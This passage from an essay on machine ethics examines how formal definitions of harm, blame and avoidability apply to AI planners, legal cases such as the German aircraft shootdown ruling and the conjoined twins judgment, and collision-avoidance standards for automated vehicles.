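However, Treatment 2 kills twenty people, and the measure counts only ten of those deaths as harm, because the other ten people would have died of the disease anyway. For a drug this seems acceptable, because nobody can tell the two groups apart and every patient's chances improve. It would be much less acceptable if a doctor knew which ten the disease was going to kill and gave them something lethal.

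Richens and colleagues have a second version of the measure for cases of pre-emption, which ignores an action's effects along chosen causal paths. To judge Alice's theft, we hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob and ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed him either. Bob would have kept his clubs, so the theft harmed him. They call this the direct harm, to distinguish it from the total harm, which is measured with nothing held fixed.

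It is hard to know when to use direct harm and when to use total harm. Suppose Eve has captured Bob and means to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly. In another case, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. Richens and colleagues point out that the same equations describe both cases, yet people tend to say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob in order to spare him the torture.

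This explanation depends on Alice's motive, which is not in the equations. A modeller who already knows the right verdict can pick the version that gives it, but the measure does not help a planner choose between them. For the man on the railway line, the direct harm of the shot is the loss of his whole future, and the total harm is the loss of the time between step 1 and step 2.

### A causal definition of harm

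Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, want a single definition that handles pre-emption without such a choice. Under their definition, an action harms a person if the outcome is worse for the person than a default level, such as being alive and unhurt, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, one switches to the alternative and may hold other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If one holds that fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

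Their paper applies this to a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a camp. One of two neighboring camps holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone cannot tell which is which. It considers only what happens to the refugees, who will die if it does nothing, so bombing cannot make the outcome worse for them. It bombs the refugees. On the causal definition it harmed them, although they would have died anyway.

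In another example, an automated car is heading towards a stationary car on a motorway. The manufacturer allows a driver ten seconds to take over, but the cars will collide in eight. The automated car steers into the safety fence, injuring its occupant, Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured both drivers much more severely. Beckers and colleagues give Bob's outcome a value of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the car.

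Bob did not hit the stationary car. If one holds that fixed and removes the swerve, he is unhurt, so under the causal definition the swerve harmed him. But no plan leads to this outcome, in which his car drives straight on and hits nothing. Under this definition, a planner can therefore harm somebody even when it could not have spared them.

Strict harm also requires that the actual outcome be no better for the person than what the alternative would really have led to. Going straight on would have been worse for Bob, so the swerve harmed him but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the obstacle through the oncoming lane. If alerting him was an option and he is right about how he would have driven, the swerve did strictly harm him. As with the sandbank, the dispute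 is about which plans were available.

The distinction between harm and strict harm is useful for classifying cases where the victim is doomed. The man on the railway line ends up dead whether or not the planner shoots him, so the shot strictly harms him. Shooting Bob to save him from torture harms him, but not strictly. However, stealing one dollar to prevent a theft of two is also a non-strict harm, so the definition cannot explain why people judge it differently from the mercy killing.

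Richens and colleagues object that the causal definition counts too many acts as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer on the bank could try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, and suppose that the officer had swum out, the soldier lives. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier by staying put, though most people would say that the officer did nothing to him. It even counts this as strict harm, because a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no better off.

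Neither the officer nor the planner who shoots the trapped man could have prevented the death, but the planner fired a bullet. This definition lets omissions be causes, so it needs another way to tell the two apart. Beckers and colleagues could use the default level, as they do for ordinary failures to help, such as not giving Robin a set of golf clubs. But the second sharpshooter clearly harms the soldier, so the default has to be that the soldier lives, and with that default the officer harms him too.

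### Rankings that go in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) criticize a simpler version of the counterfactual account, which counts how many people a treatment leaves better or worse off. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects and a cure without them.

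| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| none | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| strong antibiotics | 1/2 get the extensively resistant form, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| weak antibiotics | 5/6 get the multidrug-resistant form, 1/6 recover without side effects |

No patient can try two treatments at once, so a trial can give only a range for the number of people harmed. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between a half and two-thirds of patients better off and the rest worse off. The figures are the same for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment.

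The circle arises because the count gives a patient saved from death the same weight as one saved from nausea. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected values instead, which always gives a consistent order once someone has assigned a value to each outcome. If the six outcomes are worth 1 to 6 points, all three treatments average 3.5. With other reasonable values, strong antibiotics can rank first or last.

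Their objection applies only partly to Richens and colleagues' measure, which takes the size of each gain and loss into account. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected value between an action and the default, so a planner that switches only when benefit exceeds harm can never end up back at an action it has left. The problem also doesn't arise when there are only two outcomes, such as life and death. Comparing expected values has a drawback too, because it cannot distinguish a treatment that kills from one that lets the disease kill. The two treatments for the first disease have the same expected value because each saves 80 patients in 100.

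### Passengers on a hijacked aircraft

In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over the banks of Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he later landed without resistance. Partly in response to this and to the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law in 2005 that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft. The minister could do this only if someone evidently meant to use the aircraft to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Six people brought a complaint against the law, arguing that as frequent flyers they might be aboard a plane that was shot down.

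The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared this power void for two reasons. The constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in this kind of emergency, and killing innocent passengers and crew violates their right to life and their human dignity.

Defenders of the law had argued that the people on board were doomed anyway. The judges answered, first, that a person's life and dignity have the same protection however long that person has left to live, and second, that nobody could usually establish in time that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told them that interceptors can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, and that people could generally only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. Cabin crew added that the situation on board can change within seconds and that messages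 reach the ground through several unreliable links. The passengers might also make shooting the plane down unnecessary. According to the Court's account of 11 September, people on board the fourth aircraft may have forced it off course.

Better information could overcome the second answer but not the first. The judges also dismissed the idea that passengers consent to such a death by boarding, calling it an "entirely preposterous fiction". They rejected the view that the passengers had become part of the weapon. They accepted that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but held that it may use only constitutional means to do so.

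According to the Court, the state would be killing the passengers as a means to save others. The Court uses "means" more broadly than Lindner and colleagues do. Shooting down the aircraft would protect the people on the ground even if the passengers survived, so under the formal test the passengers' deaths are a side effect. The judges were concerned that the state would be deciding over the lives of helpless people as if they were objects. None of the three formal rules against harm captures this concern.

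The Federal Constitutional Court reached a different conclusion about aircraft with only attackers on board. Attackers set events in motion and can stop them at any time by turning away, so shooting them down treats them as responsible for what they do. The court found the law acceptable in substance for such cases, but it was still void because the federal government had no power to pass it. The court expressly left open whether someone who ordered a shootdown anyway would be guilty of a crime.

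### The conjoined twins

In September 2000, the English Court of Appeal decided the case of two baby girls, whom the judges called Jodie and Mary, who were joined at the lower abdomen (*In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)*, 2001). Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and she lived only because a shared artery brought her blood from Jodie. Doctors expected Jodie's heart to fail within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer, and then both would die. If surgeons separated them, Jodie could expect a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. The twins' parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused to consent to the death of one child for the sake of the other.

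The hospital asked the courts whether it could lawfully operate. The first judge said yes, reasoning that the operation merely withdrew Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may sometimes stop feeding a patient. The three appeal judges rejected this argument because cutting into a child is an act, not an omission, but they still allowed the operation.

According to the law report's headnote, the judges held that the operation was an act of necessity to avoid an "inevitable and irreparable evil". Its purpose was to save Jodie, and in these unique circumstances the surgeons' knowledge that Mary would die sooner did not amount to a criminal intention to kill her. The judges compared what the operation offered each girl, given her actual condition, because they did not think they could lawfully weigh the worth of one girl's life against the other's. The operation gave Jodie the prospect of a normal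 life and would only hasten Mary's death, which was already certain.

Beyond this the judges disagreed. Two thought the operation was against Mary's interests because it would end her life early and do nothing else for her. The third, Lord Justice Robert Walker, thought it was in both girls' interests, because Mary would gain a body of her own and without it her remaining months would bring her nothing except possible pain. Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to self-defence, with the doctors coming to Jodie's aid. In *Siamese Twins Case Presents Serious Legal Doubts*, the Australian judge Michael Kirby quotes the protest Ward imagined Jodie making if she could speak, "stop it, Mary, you're killing me", and remarks that the three judges' reasons could hardly have been more different.

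Surgeons separated the twins in November 2000. Jodie survived and Mary died. Wheeler (2019), in *Separating conjoined twins*, doubts that the judgment would protect surgeons today, who might have to convince a jury that they had not committed murder or that they had a defence.

### Why the courts reached different results

The two cases have the same outcomes. If nobody acts, everyone dies. If somebody acts, the only people who die are those who would have died anyway. The do-no-harm rule therefore permits both the operation and the shooting, provided that the wreckage hits nobody, and the Asimovian rule forbids holding back in either case. The formal ban on harm as a means does not distinguish the cases either, since Jodie would have been saved even if Mary had somehow survived. Judged by the amount of life lost, the shooting would be easier to justify, because Mary stood to lose months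 and the passengers perhaps only minutes, yet it was Mary's killing that a court allowed.

Part of the explanation is that doctors had examined the twins for weeks and were convinced of what would happen, while a minister would have to judge a hijacking within minutes from incomplete information. But the German judges said that the passengers' lives would be fully protected in any case, so certainty alone would not have changed their decision.

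The cases also differ in where the danger came from. Mary was as innocent as the passengers, but her body was killing Jodie, whereas the passengers were merely near the danger. This puts her somewhere between the passengers and the hijackers. It also distinguishes her from the boy in the Victorian case of Dudley and Stephens, whom shipwrecked sailors killed for food. The boy was no threat to them, and necessity is not a defence to such a killing. However, only Ward compared Mary's case to self-defence, so that comparison cannot be the whole basis of the judgment.

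The courts were also answering different questions. The German judges had to decide whether parliament may authorize the state in advance to kill innocent people in all future cases, while the English judges had to decide about one operation, which they repeatedly stressed was unique. The German judges left criminal liability open, so their ruling is compatible with excusing a minister after the event. Finally, human dignity is the highest value in the German constitution, and saving other lives cannot justify violating it, whereas the English judges had to reconcile conflicting duties to the two twins and looked for the least harmful choice. I think these last two differences explain the most. A planner's rule resembles the German statute more than the English declaration, because its designers also have to grant permission in advance for cases they have not seen.

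### Is "they would have died anyway" a permission?

The case for letting a planner cause a harm that would have happened anyway is strongest when the killing saves somebody. If the large man is not pushed off the collapsing footbridge, he lives only one more step and the five people on the track die. People who did not yet know whether they would be on the bridge or on the track would have good reason to want a rule that allows the push, because the man would lose almost nothing and the five would be saved. A mercy killing such as Alice's may even benefit the person who dies, although one would want to know whether Bob agreed.

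Opponents can reply that the same reasoning would allow killings that no one accepts. Oates, who represented Mary as Official Solicitor, recalls in *The court's role in life and death decisions* that one commentator likened Mary's position to being on death row. The comparison counts against permitting the harm, because a guard who kills a prisoner the night before an execution commits murder. A defender can fairly answer that the guard saves nobody, but in doing so concedes that an approaching death does not by itself justify killing.

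The permission also fails when two planners use it at once. Suppose two guards shoot a healthy prisoner at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If each guard's planner treats the other guard's shot as an outside event, the prisoner dies whatever that planner does. Both rules then permit both shots, although he was in no danger from anyone else.

One remedy is to count someone as doomed only if no other person is still free to prevent the death. The train, the collapsing bridge and Mary's failing heart and lungs would pass this test. The second guard's shot would fail it, as would a hijacking, because the hijackers can turn away until the last moment. The test would therefore give the German verdict for the passengers and the English one for Mary. But it would be harsh for Alice and Bob. Eve is free to spare Bob until she begins, so Alice could not rely on the permission,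 however sure she was of what Eve would do.

Another objection is that the planner may be wrong that someone would have died anyway. The man on the railway line, for example, might have worked himself free. If the planner kills him at step 1, nobody can observe whether he would have died at step 2. A mistaken planner therefore takes the rest of his life and also removes the best evidence of its mistake.

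Some people would object to causing a harm even if the planner knew for certain that it would happen anyway. Christianity Today reported that the Archbishop of Westminster, Cormac Murphy-O'Connor, opposed the twins' separation on the ground that nobody may do wrong so that good may come of it. Nobody disputed that Mary would soon die, but in his view that had no bearing on whether surgeons might kill her. Without the operation, Jodie would die too. Those who cannot accept that result can allow the operation and still forbid shooting the man on the railway line, since his death saves no one.

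## How should a planner treat harm it can only probably prevent?

The definitions of avoidable and unavoidable harm assume that the planner knows each plan's outcome, but usually it has only probabilities. In version A of the car without brakes, the sandbank might overturn the car, and the pedestrian might jump clear if the car stays on course.

Under uncertainty, "avoidable" could mean that some plan is certain to prevent the harm. Hardly any harm would then be avoidable, since the pedestrian could die of a heart attack whatever the car does. The Asimovian rule, which forbids a plan if another plan would avoid any of its harms, would therefore permit almost everything. If "avoidable" instead means that some plan makes the harm less likely, almost every harm is avoidable and the rule permits almost nothing. For example, if steering into the sandbank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the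 passenger and staying on course has none, the Asimovian rule would forbid steering because of that tiny risk. The do-no-harm rule would too, since leaving out the steering removes the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that nobody can plausibly forbid every act that might kill an innocent person, since driving a friend to the airport carries that risk and is surely permissible.

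### Ignoring small risks

A planner could disregard risks below some threshold, for example by permitting an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is less than 0.1%. Choosing the sandbank passes this test and staying on course fails it, as one would want. But it is hard to justify 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%, and thresholds give strange results when risks are combined.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine two skiers, each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman may shoot a deliberate killer but not an innocent skier who is unaware of the danger, and cannot tell which the skiers are. Suppose the marksman may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%, and each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. The marksman may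 then shoot either skier alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%. If the marksman judges each shot separately, killing both skiers is permissible with two bullets but not with one.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the threshold should apply to the risk for each person, which is only 6% for either skier. This solves the bullet problem but, as Michael Huemer objects, it favours spreading risk over many people. With a threshold of 0.1%, a planner could expose 10,000 people to a 0.09% risk of death each, which would kill nine of them on average, but could not expose one person to a risk of 0.11%.

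### Adding up expected harm

Expected harm is the seriousness of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. It doesn't depend on how we divide an action into parts. Shooting the two skiers amounts to 0.12 expected killings of innocent people, whether the marksman uses one bullet or two.

Maximizing expected value is also sensible when nobody can identify the best plan. In another of Jackson's examples, a doctor called Jill is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives partial relief a value of 90, a cure 100 and death −100. Drug A then has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of 0, so Jill should prescribe A. The remaining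 skin complaint is an avoidable harm by the original definition, because one of her plans would prevent it. A planner that had to avoid every avoidable harm would therefore have to risk killing the patient.

In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) objects that an expected-value calculation treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people as equivalent to killing one person for certain. It also lets one person's benefit cancel another's loss, even if the person who loses never agreed to the risk. Hansson adds that companies hardly ever defend a serious accident as an acceptable result of a policy that was beneficial overall, which suggests that people stop accepting the calculation once the harm has happened. This last argument is weak because a company facing lawsuits and bad publicity has reasons not to mention even a sound calculation.

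### How much difference the choice made

A planner that leaves someone with an 80% risk of death may have done very badly or as well as possible, depending on the alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, therefore measure blame by how much a choice raised the probability of a harm. If a is the chosen act, a′ an alternative and h the harm, the difference is

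δ(a, a′, h) = max(0, P(h if a) − P(h if a′)).

Some alternatives are too much to ask. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the difference is 1, but few people would blame Bob for Tom's death. The formula for blame therefore includes the cost of the alternative:

blame(a, a′, h) = δ(a, a′, h) × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N.

Here c is the expected cost of an act, such as effort, distress or danger, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less an alternative's cost reduces the blame. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for h is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

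When every outcome is certain and all acts cost the same, a harm that occurs scores 1 if it was avoidable and 0 if it was unavoidable. The Asimovian rule then permits exactly those plans in which every harm scores 0.

Suppose a doctor withholds two treatments, one that would lower a patient's risk of death from 0.9 to 0.8 and one that would lower another patient's risk from 0.1 to 0. If giving the treatments would cost the doctor nothing extra, the blame is 0.1 in each case (0.9 − 0.8 and 0.1 − 0). If N is 10 and giving either treatment costs 4 more than withholding it, the blame in each case falls to 0.1 × (10 − 4)/10 = 0.06. A doctor who gives the treatment has a blame of 0 in both cases, even though the first patient will probably still die.

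| Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Blame for withholding it (equal costs) | Deaths among 100 untreated patients | Deaths that treatment would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

The equal scores make sense for a planner deciding whom to treat, since either treatment saves ten patients in every hundred. But they don't show whether a particular death was avoidable. If an untreated patient dies, treatment would certainly have prevented the death if the patient was of the second kind, but the chance is only one in nine for the first kind, assuming that treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. The formula does not reflect this difference because it uses the probabilities from before the act. An investigator who wants to know how avoidable a death was also needs the last two columns.

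The score applies to one harm at a time, so a better alternative increases the blame only for the harms it makes less likely. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would lower one person's risk of death to 0.2 but wouldn't help the other five. An agent who does nothing gets a blame score of 0 for those five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

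But like the Asimovian rule, the formula does not weigh one harm against another. Under it, a bystander who diverts the tram to save five people is fully blameworthy for the death of the one, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. They use a separate definition of intention to explain why people judge the bystander less harshly.

The result also depends on whose probabilities one uses. A drunk driver may sincerely believe an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor who hasn't read a drug's warnings may believe the drug is safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have had after reading the warnings. Otherwise, people could reduce their blame by staying ignorant.

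### Looking back from each possible future

Hansson's alternative to expected harm is "hypothetical retrospection". Before deciding, the planner imagines each way things might turn out and asks whether its choice would still be defensible, given what it knew when it chose. If a factory owner installs a fire alarm and there is never a fire, the alarm was still a reasonable purchase. If there is a fire, the owner may regret not buying a much better sprinkler system, but the decision may still have been right if a fire was unlikely and the sprinklers would have used up money needed elsewhere.

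Hansson advises the planner to find, for each option, the future in which choosing it would be hardest to defend. An option is permissible if it is acceptable when judged from every future. If no option passes that test, the planner should choose the one whose worst case is least unacceptable. Probabilities matter here only as part of the argument about whether a choice was defensible.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) turned this procedure into a formal method for single decisions, and *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extended it to sequences of actions. In the extended method, an outcome counts against a plan under a given moral theory only if the theory ranks a possible outcome of another plan higher and also favoured that other plan before anyone knew the result. For example, a company can make a beauty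 product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the research and the drug fails, the failure doesn't count against the choice, because research was the better choice before the result was known.

Kolker and colleagues score each plan by its "non-acceptability", the probability of an outcome that counts against the plan. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest score.

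### The lost insulin

Kolker and colleagues apply this to Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. A delivery will arrive in two hours, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. His chance of surviving until the delivery is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. He could instead enter his neighbour Carla's house and take her insulin without permission, which might kill her.

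The planner uses two moral theories and ranks them equally. One is a utilitarian theory that gives each death a value of −10, and the other is an absolute rule that forbids stealing.

| Plan | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Does it count against the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal survives | 0.16 | 0 | no |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | yes, on utilitarian grounds |
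| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 | yes, on utilitarian grounds |
| Take the insulin | both live | 0.60 | 0 | yes, because of the theft |
| Take the insulin | Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | yes, because of the theft |
| Take the insulin | Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | yes, because of the theft |
| Take the insulin | both die | 0.10 | −20 | yes, because of the theft |

Waiting has an expected utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4, and taking the insulin has one of −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5, so taking it is better on the utilitarian theory. Both outcomes in which Hal waits and dies therefore count against waiting, which scores 0.24 + 0.6 = 0.84. The deaths that may follow the theft don't count against taking the insulin on utilitarian grounds, because waiting has the lower expected utility. But every outcome of taking the insulin involves a theft that waiting would have avoided, so taking it scores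 1.0.

These are the published scores, but the published formula doesn't quite produce them. It multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of objections to that outcome. Each of the three possible outcomes of waiting adds a separate objection to the theft, so taking the insulin should score 3.0. The published 1.0 is correct if only one objection per theory counts against each outcome. Waiting scores 0.84 either way, so the choice is the same.

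Under this method, Hal should therefore wait, although waiting leads to 0.84 expected deaths and taking the insulin leads to 0.5. This result comes entirely from the rule against stealing. With the utilitarian theory alone, taking the insulin would score 0. In general, when the only theory is utilitarian, the plans that score 0 are exactly those with the highest expected utility. If one plan has a higher expected utility than another, at least one of its outcomes must be better than at least one of the other's, so the other plan scores above 0.

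With two theories, the score does not reflect how serious each objection is, so a theft that saves both lives counts as much as a death. Waiting would also keep its score of 0.84 if taking the insulin were only slightly better in expectation, as long as it still had some chance of saving both people. Designers can avoid this equal weighting by ranking the theories, much as in a least-violation rule. If the utilitarian theory ranks first, it blocks the objection to stealing and Hal takes the insulin, but if the ban ranks first, he waits.

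Kolker and colleagues also tested a more detailed version in which the delivery is 200 minutes away and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten-minute step without insulin. His chance of surviving the wait is about one in 91 million. The planner treated Hal's and Carla's wellbeing as separate theories. When these ranked equally, it chose to steal the insulin, with a score of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised the score to 0.237 but did not change the choice, probably partly because Hal often dies before he can steal anything, and the ban counts only against outcomes in which he succeeds. When Carla's wellbeing ranked above Hal's, the planner kept him at home.

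In the original case, Hansson's own fallback rule would compare the worst outcomes instead of adding up probabilities. Hal would have to decide which is harder to defend, the theft if Carla dies of it or waiting if he dies himself. This takes the seriousness of each outcome into account, but it requires a judgement that the numbers in the table don't provide.

### When other people's choices are uncertain

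A planner may know exactly what its actions do and still not know what other people will do. Grandi and colleagues show that planning for either the best case or the worst can leave it unable to choose. If several agents could empty a bin, an optimistic planner has no reason to do it, because in the best case somebody else will. A pessimistic childcare robot has no reason to refrain from taking the children's toys, because in the worst case the children will take toys from each other whatever the robot does.

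"Anticipated responsibility" gives these planners a reason to act well. For each thing that others might do, the planner checks whether it could have prevented the bad result by acting differently while they acted the same. If so, it risks being responsible for letting the result happen. The agent runs this risk if it leaves the bin full, but not if it empties it. Similarly, the robot that leaves the toys alone cannot be to blame if a child takes one.

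Parker and colleagues prove that agents who share a goal can coordinate even if they cannot communicate. If each chooses a plan under which it could not be responsible in this way for failure, they will reach the goal unless it was impossible from the start.

Such plans don't always exist. In another of their examples, two cars approach a junction, and the first doesn't know whether the second has already crossed. Each car can move or wait in each of two time steps, and they collide if both try to cross at once. If the first car moves immediately, the second may do the same, causing a collision that waiting would have prevented. If it waits and then moves, the second may also have waited, and moving immediately would have prevented the collision. The first car can rule out responsibility for a collision only by never crossing, but then it is responsible for failing to reach the other side.

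This happens because the model has no probabilities, so a remote chance of a collision counts as much as a likely one. Parker and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to require the bad result to be reasonably likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can make this distinction. If the other car has a 2% chance of moving now and a 40% chance of waiting and then moving, the first car's blame for a possible collision is at most 0.02 if it moves now and 0.4 if it waits and then moves.

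De Giacomo and colleagues offer a different refinement, "inexcusable" responsibility, which counts only alternatives that dominate the agent's choice. An alternative dominates if it is at least as good at avoiding the harm whatever the others do, and better in some cases. Suppose two drivers meet head-on on a narrow road, and each can only swerve north or south. Both swerve north and collide. Either driver could have prevented the crash by swerving south, but they would also have crashed if both had swerved south. Neither choice dominates the other, so neither driver is inexcusably responsible.

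### Do small avoidable risks add up unnoticed?

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route with a 1 in 2,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, or a slightly longer route with no risk. A risk threshold of 0.1% per trip permits the short route every time. After 1,000 trips, the chance that the robot has seriously injured at least one person is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, although no single trip exceeded the threshold.

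If the threshold applied to all 1,000 trips together, the robot could take the short route only twice. But a fixed limit on total risk forbids activities that most people want to continue. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that any sufficiently large criminal justice system will almost inevitably convict an innocent person at some point. The effect of a total limit also depends on which trips are counted together, since a company could divide the trips among 500 robots and give each its own limit.

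Expected harm doesn't have this problem. The short route adds 0.0005 expected injuries per trip, or 0.5 over 1,000 trips, so the planner can compare the risk with the time saved on one trip or on all of them and get the same answer. Even Hansson accepts expected numbers for decisions that cover many similar cases. If a country expects 400 road deaths a year with optional seat belts and 300 with compulsory ones, the 100 fewer expected deaths are a strong argument for making them compulsory.

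If the longer route has no downside, the blameworthiness formula gives the robot a score of 0.0005 per trip, so an investigator who looked at each trip separately would find almost nothing to blame. If the investigator instead treated taking the short route on all 1,000 trips as a single choice, the robot's score for injuring at least one person would be about 0.39.

The same thing can happen when the small contributions come from different people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. Each justifiably believes that the others will overfish anyway, so each has a very low degree of blameworthiness, possibly much less than an equal share of the blame. But together they could have prevented the collapse, and the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide this blame among the individuals.

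The objection therefore succeeds against a threshold that permits any sufficiently small risk, because such a threshold permits the risk whether or not it was avoidable. Hansson suggests a better reason for tolerating everyday risks, namely that they belong to a system that benefits the people exposed to them. Pedestrians accept some danger from cars partly because they may also drive. The short route might pass this test if the people along it also get faster deliveries, but not if the longer route is just as good for everyone. A planner can still use a threshold as an upper limit on the risk to any one person, if the planner also weighs smaller risks against what removing them would require.

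## How is it decided whether a crash was preventable?

Whether a crash was preventable depends on the moment from which we start comparing plans and how capable we assume the driver to be. Almost any crash is preventable if we start an hour before it, but hardly any are if we start in the last hundredth of a second. A computer that brakes a fifth of a second after a child appears can prevent crashes that a person can't, and an attentive person can prevent crashes that a tired one can't. When a company calls a crash unavoidable and its critics disagree, they may agree on every fact and differ only in the starting moment they choose or the ability they assume the driver to have.

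### The point of no return

In robotics, Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever path it follows. For a car, the state includes its position, direction and speed. The definition accounts for how the car can move and what the obstacles are doing.

LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, describes a vehicle two metres from a large wall and travelling at 100 km/h. It hasn't touched the wall, but neither braking nor steering can prevent a crash. A car that cannot reverse out of a blind alley is only trapped, because it can stop before the end and stay there.

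A vehicle that can decelerate at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. It travels a further v × t during the driver's reaction time t. Even in identical cars at the same speed, a driver who reacts more slowly therefore needs to see an obstacle from farther away to stop in time.

A car in an inevitable collision state is certain to hit something, but the state doesn't determine what it will hit. The car without brakes is in such a state in version B, although it could avoid any one of the collisions. The definition also doesn't include severity, so a car that can no longer avoid a wall may still be able to slow to walking pace before hitting it.

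In practice nobody can map inevitable collision states exactly, mainly because they depend on what everyone else is about to do. In an article on self-driving cars, Fraichard describes strategies that guarantee no collision, provided the car has an accurate model of the future. Without one, a planner can assume that other road users might go anywhere within reach, but after a few seconds they might be anywhere on the road, and no safe plan remains. Most self-driving cars work with probabilities instead, which means giving up the guarantee. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues chose probabilities for robots in crowds, because a robot that avoided every state from which a collision might be inevitable would have to stop and wait too often.

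Fraichard suggests a weaker standard that a car can meet, called passive motion safety, which requires the car to be standing still if a collision happens. If all road users met this standard, nobody would collide. A child running into the road doesn't meet it, but would at worst run into a stationary car.

If cameras recorded what everyone around the car did, an investigator can hold those movements fixed and look for a manoeuvre that would have avoided the crash. In hindsight there is nearly always one, such as changing lanes ten seconds earlier, before there was any reason to. Regulators therefore consider what a driver could have foreseen as well as what was physically possible.

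### What regulators expect of a driver

UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It forbids an active system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The system must control risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

To make this testable, the regulation describes reference drivers, which are models of human drivers whose abilities set the standard. The tester simulates a dangerous situation with a reference driver at the wheel, and a collision counts as preventable if that driver avoids it.

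One of the models simulates a driver with fixed reaction times. When a car in the next lane cuts in, the simulated driver perceives a risk once that car has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then builds up over 0.6 seconds to a deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h, the simulated car travels 19 metres between the driver perceiving the risk and starting to brake. The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, rates danger by degree and can start braking gently before a situation becomes critical.

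A computer may react much faster than 1.15 seconds. If it could have prevented a crash that the reference driver could not, the crash was avoidable in the ordinary sense but counts as unpreventable under the model. The standard doesn't require manufacturers to do better than a good human driver. That is reasonable as a minimum for approval, but it is a poor reason to tell a victim that the crash was unavoidable.

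The verdicts also depend on the quality of the models. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, ask how competent and careful the UN's two models are. If a model brakes later than good drivers do, the regulation classifies crashes that those drivers would have avoided as unpreventable. If it brakes earlier, a system can fail because of a crash that no person could have prevented.

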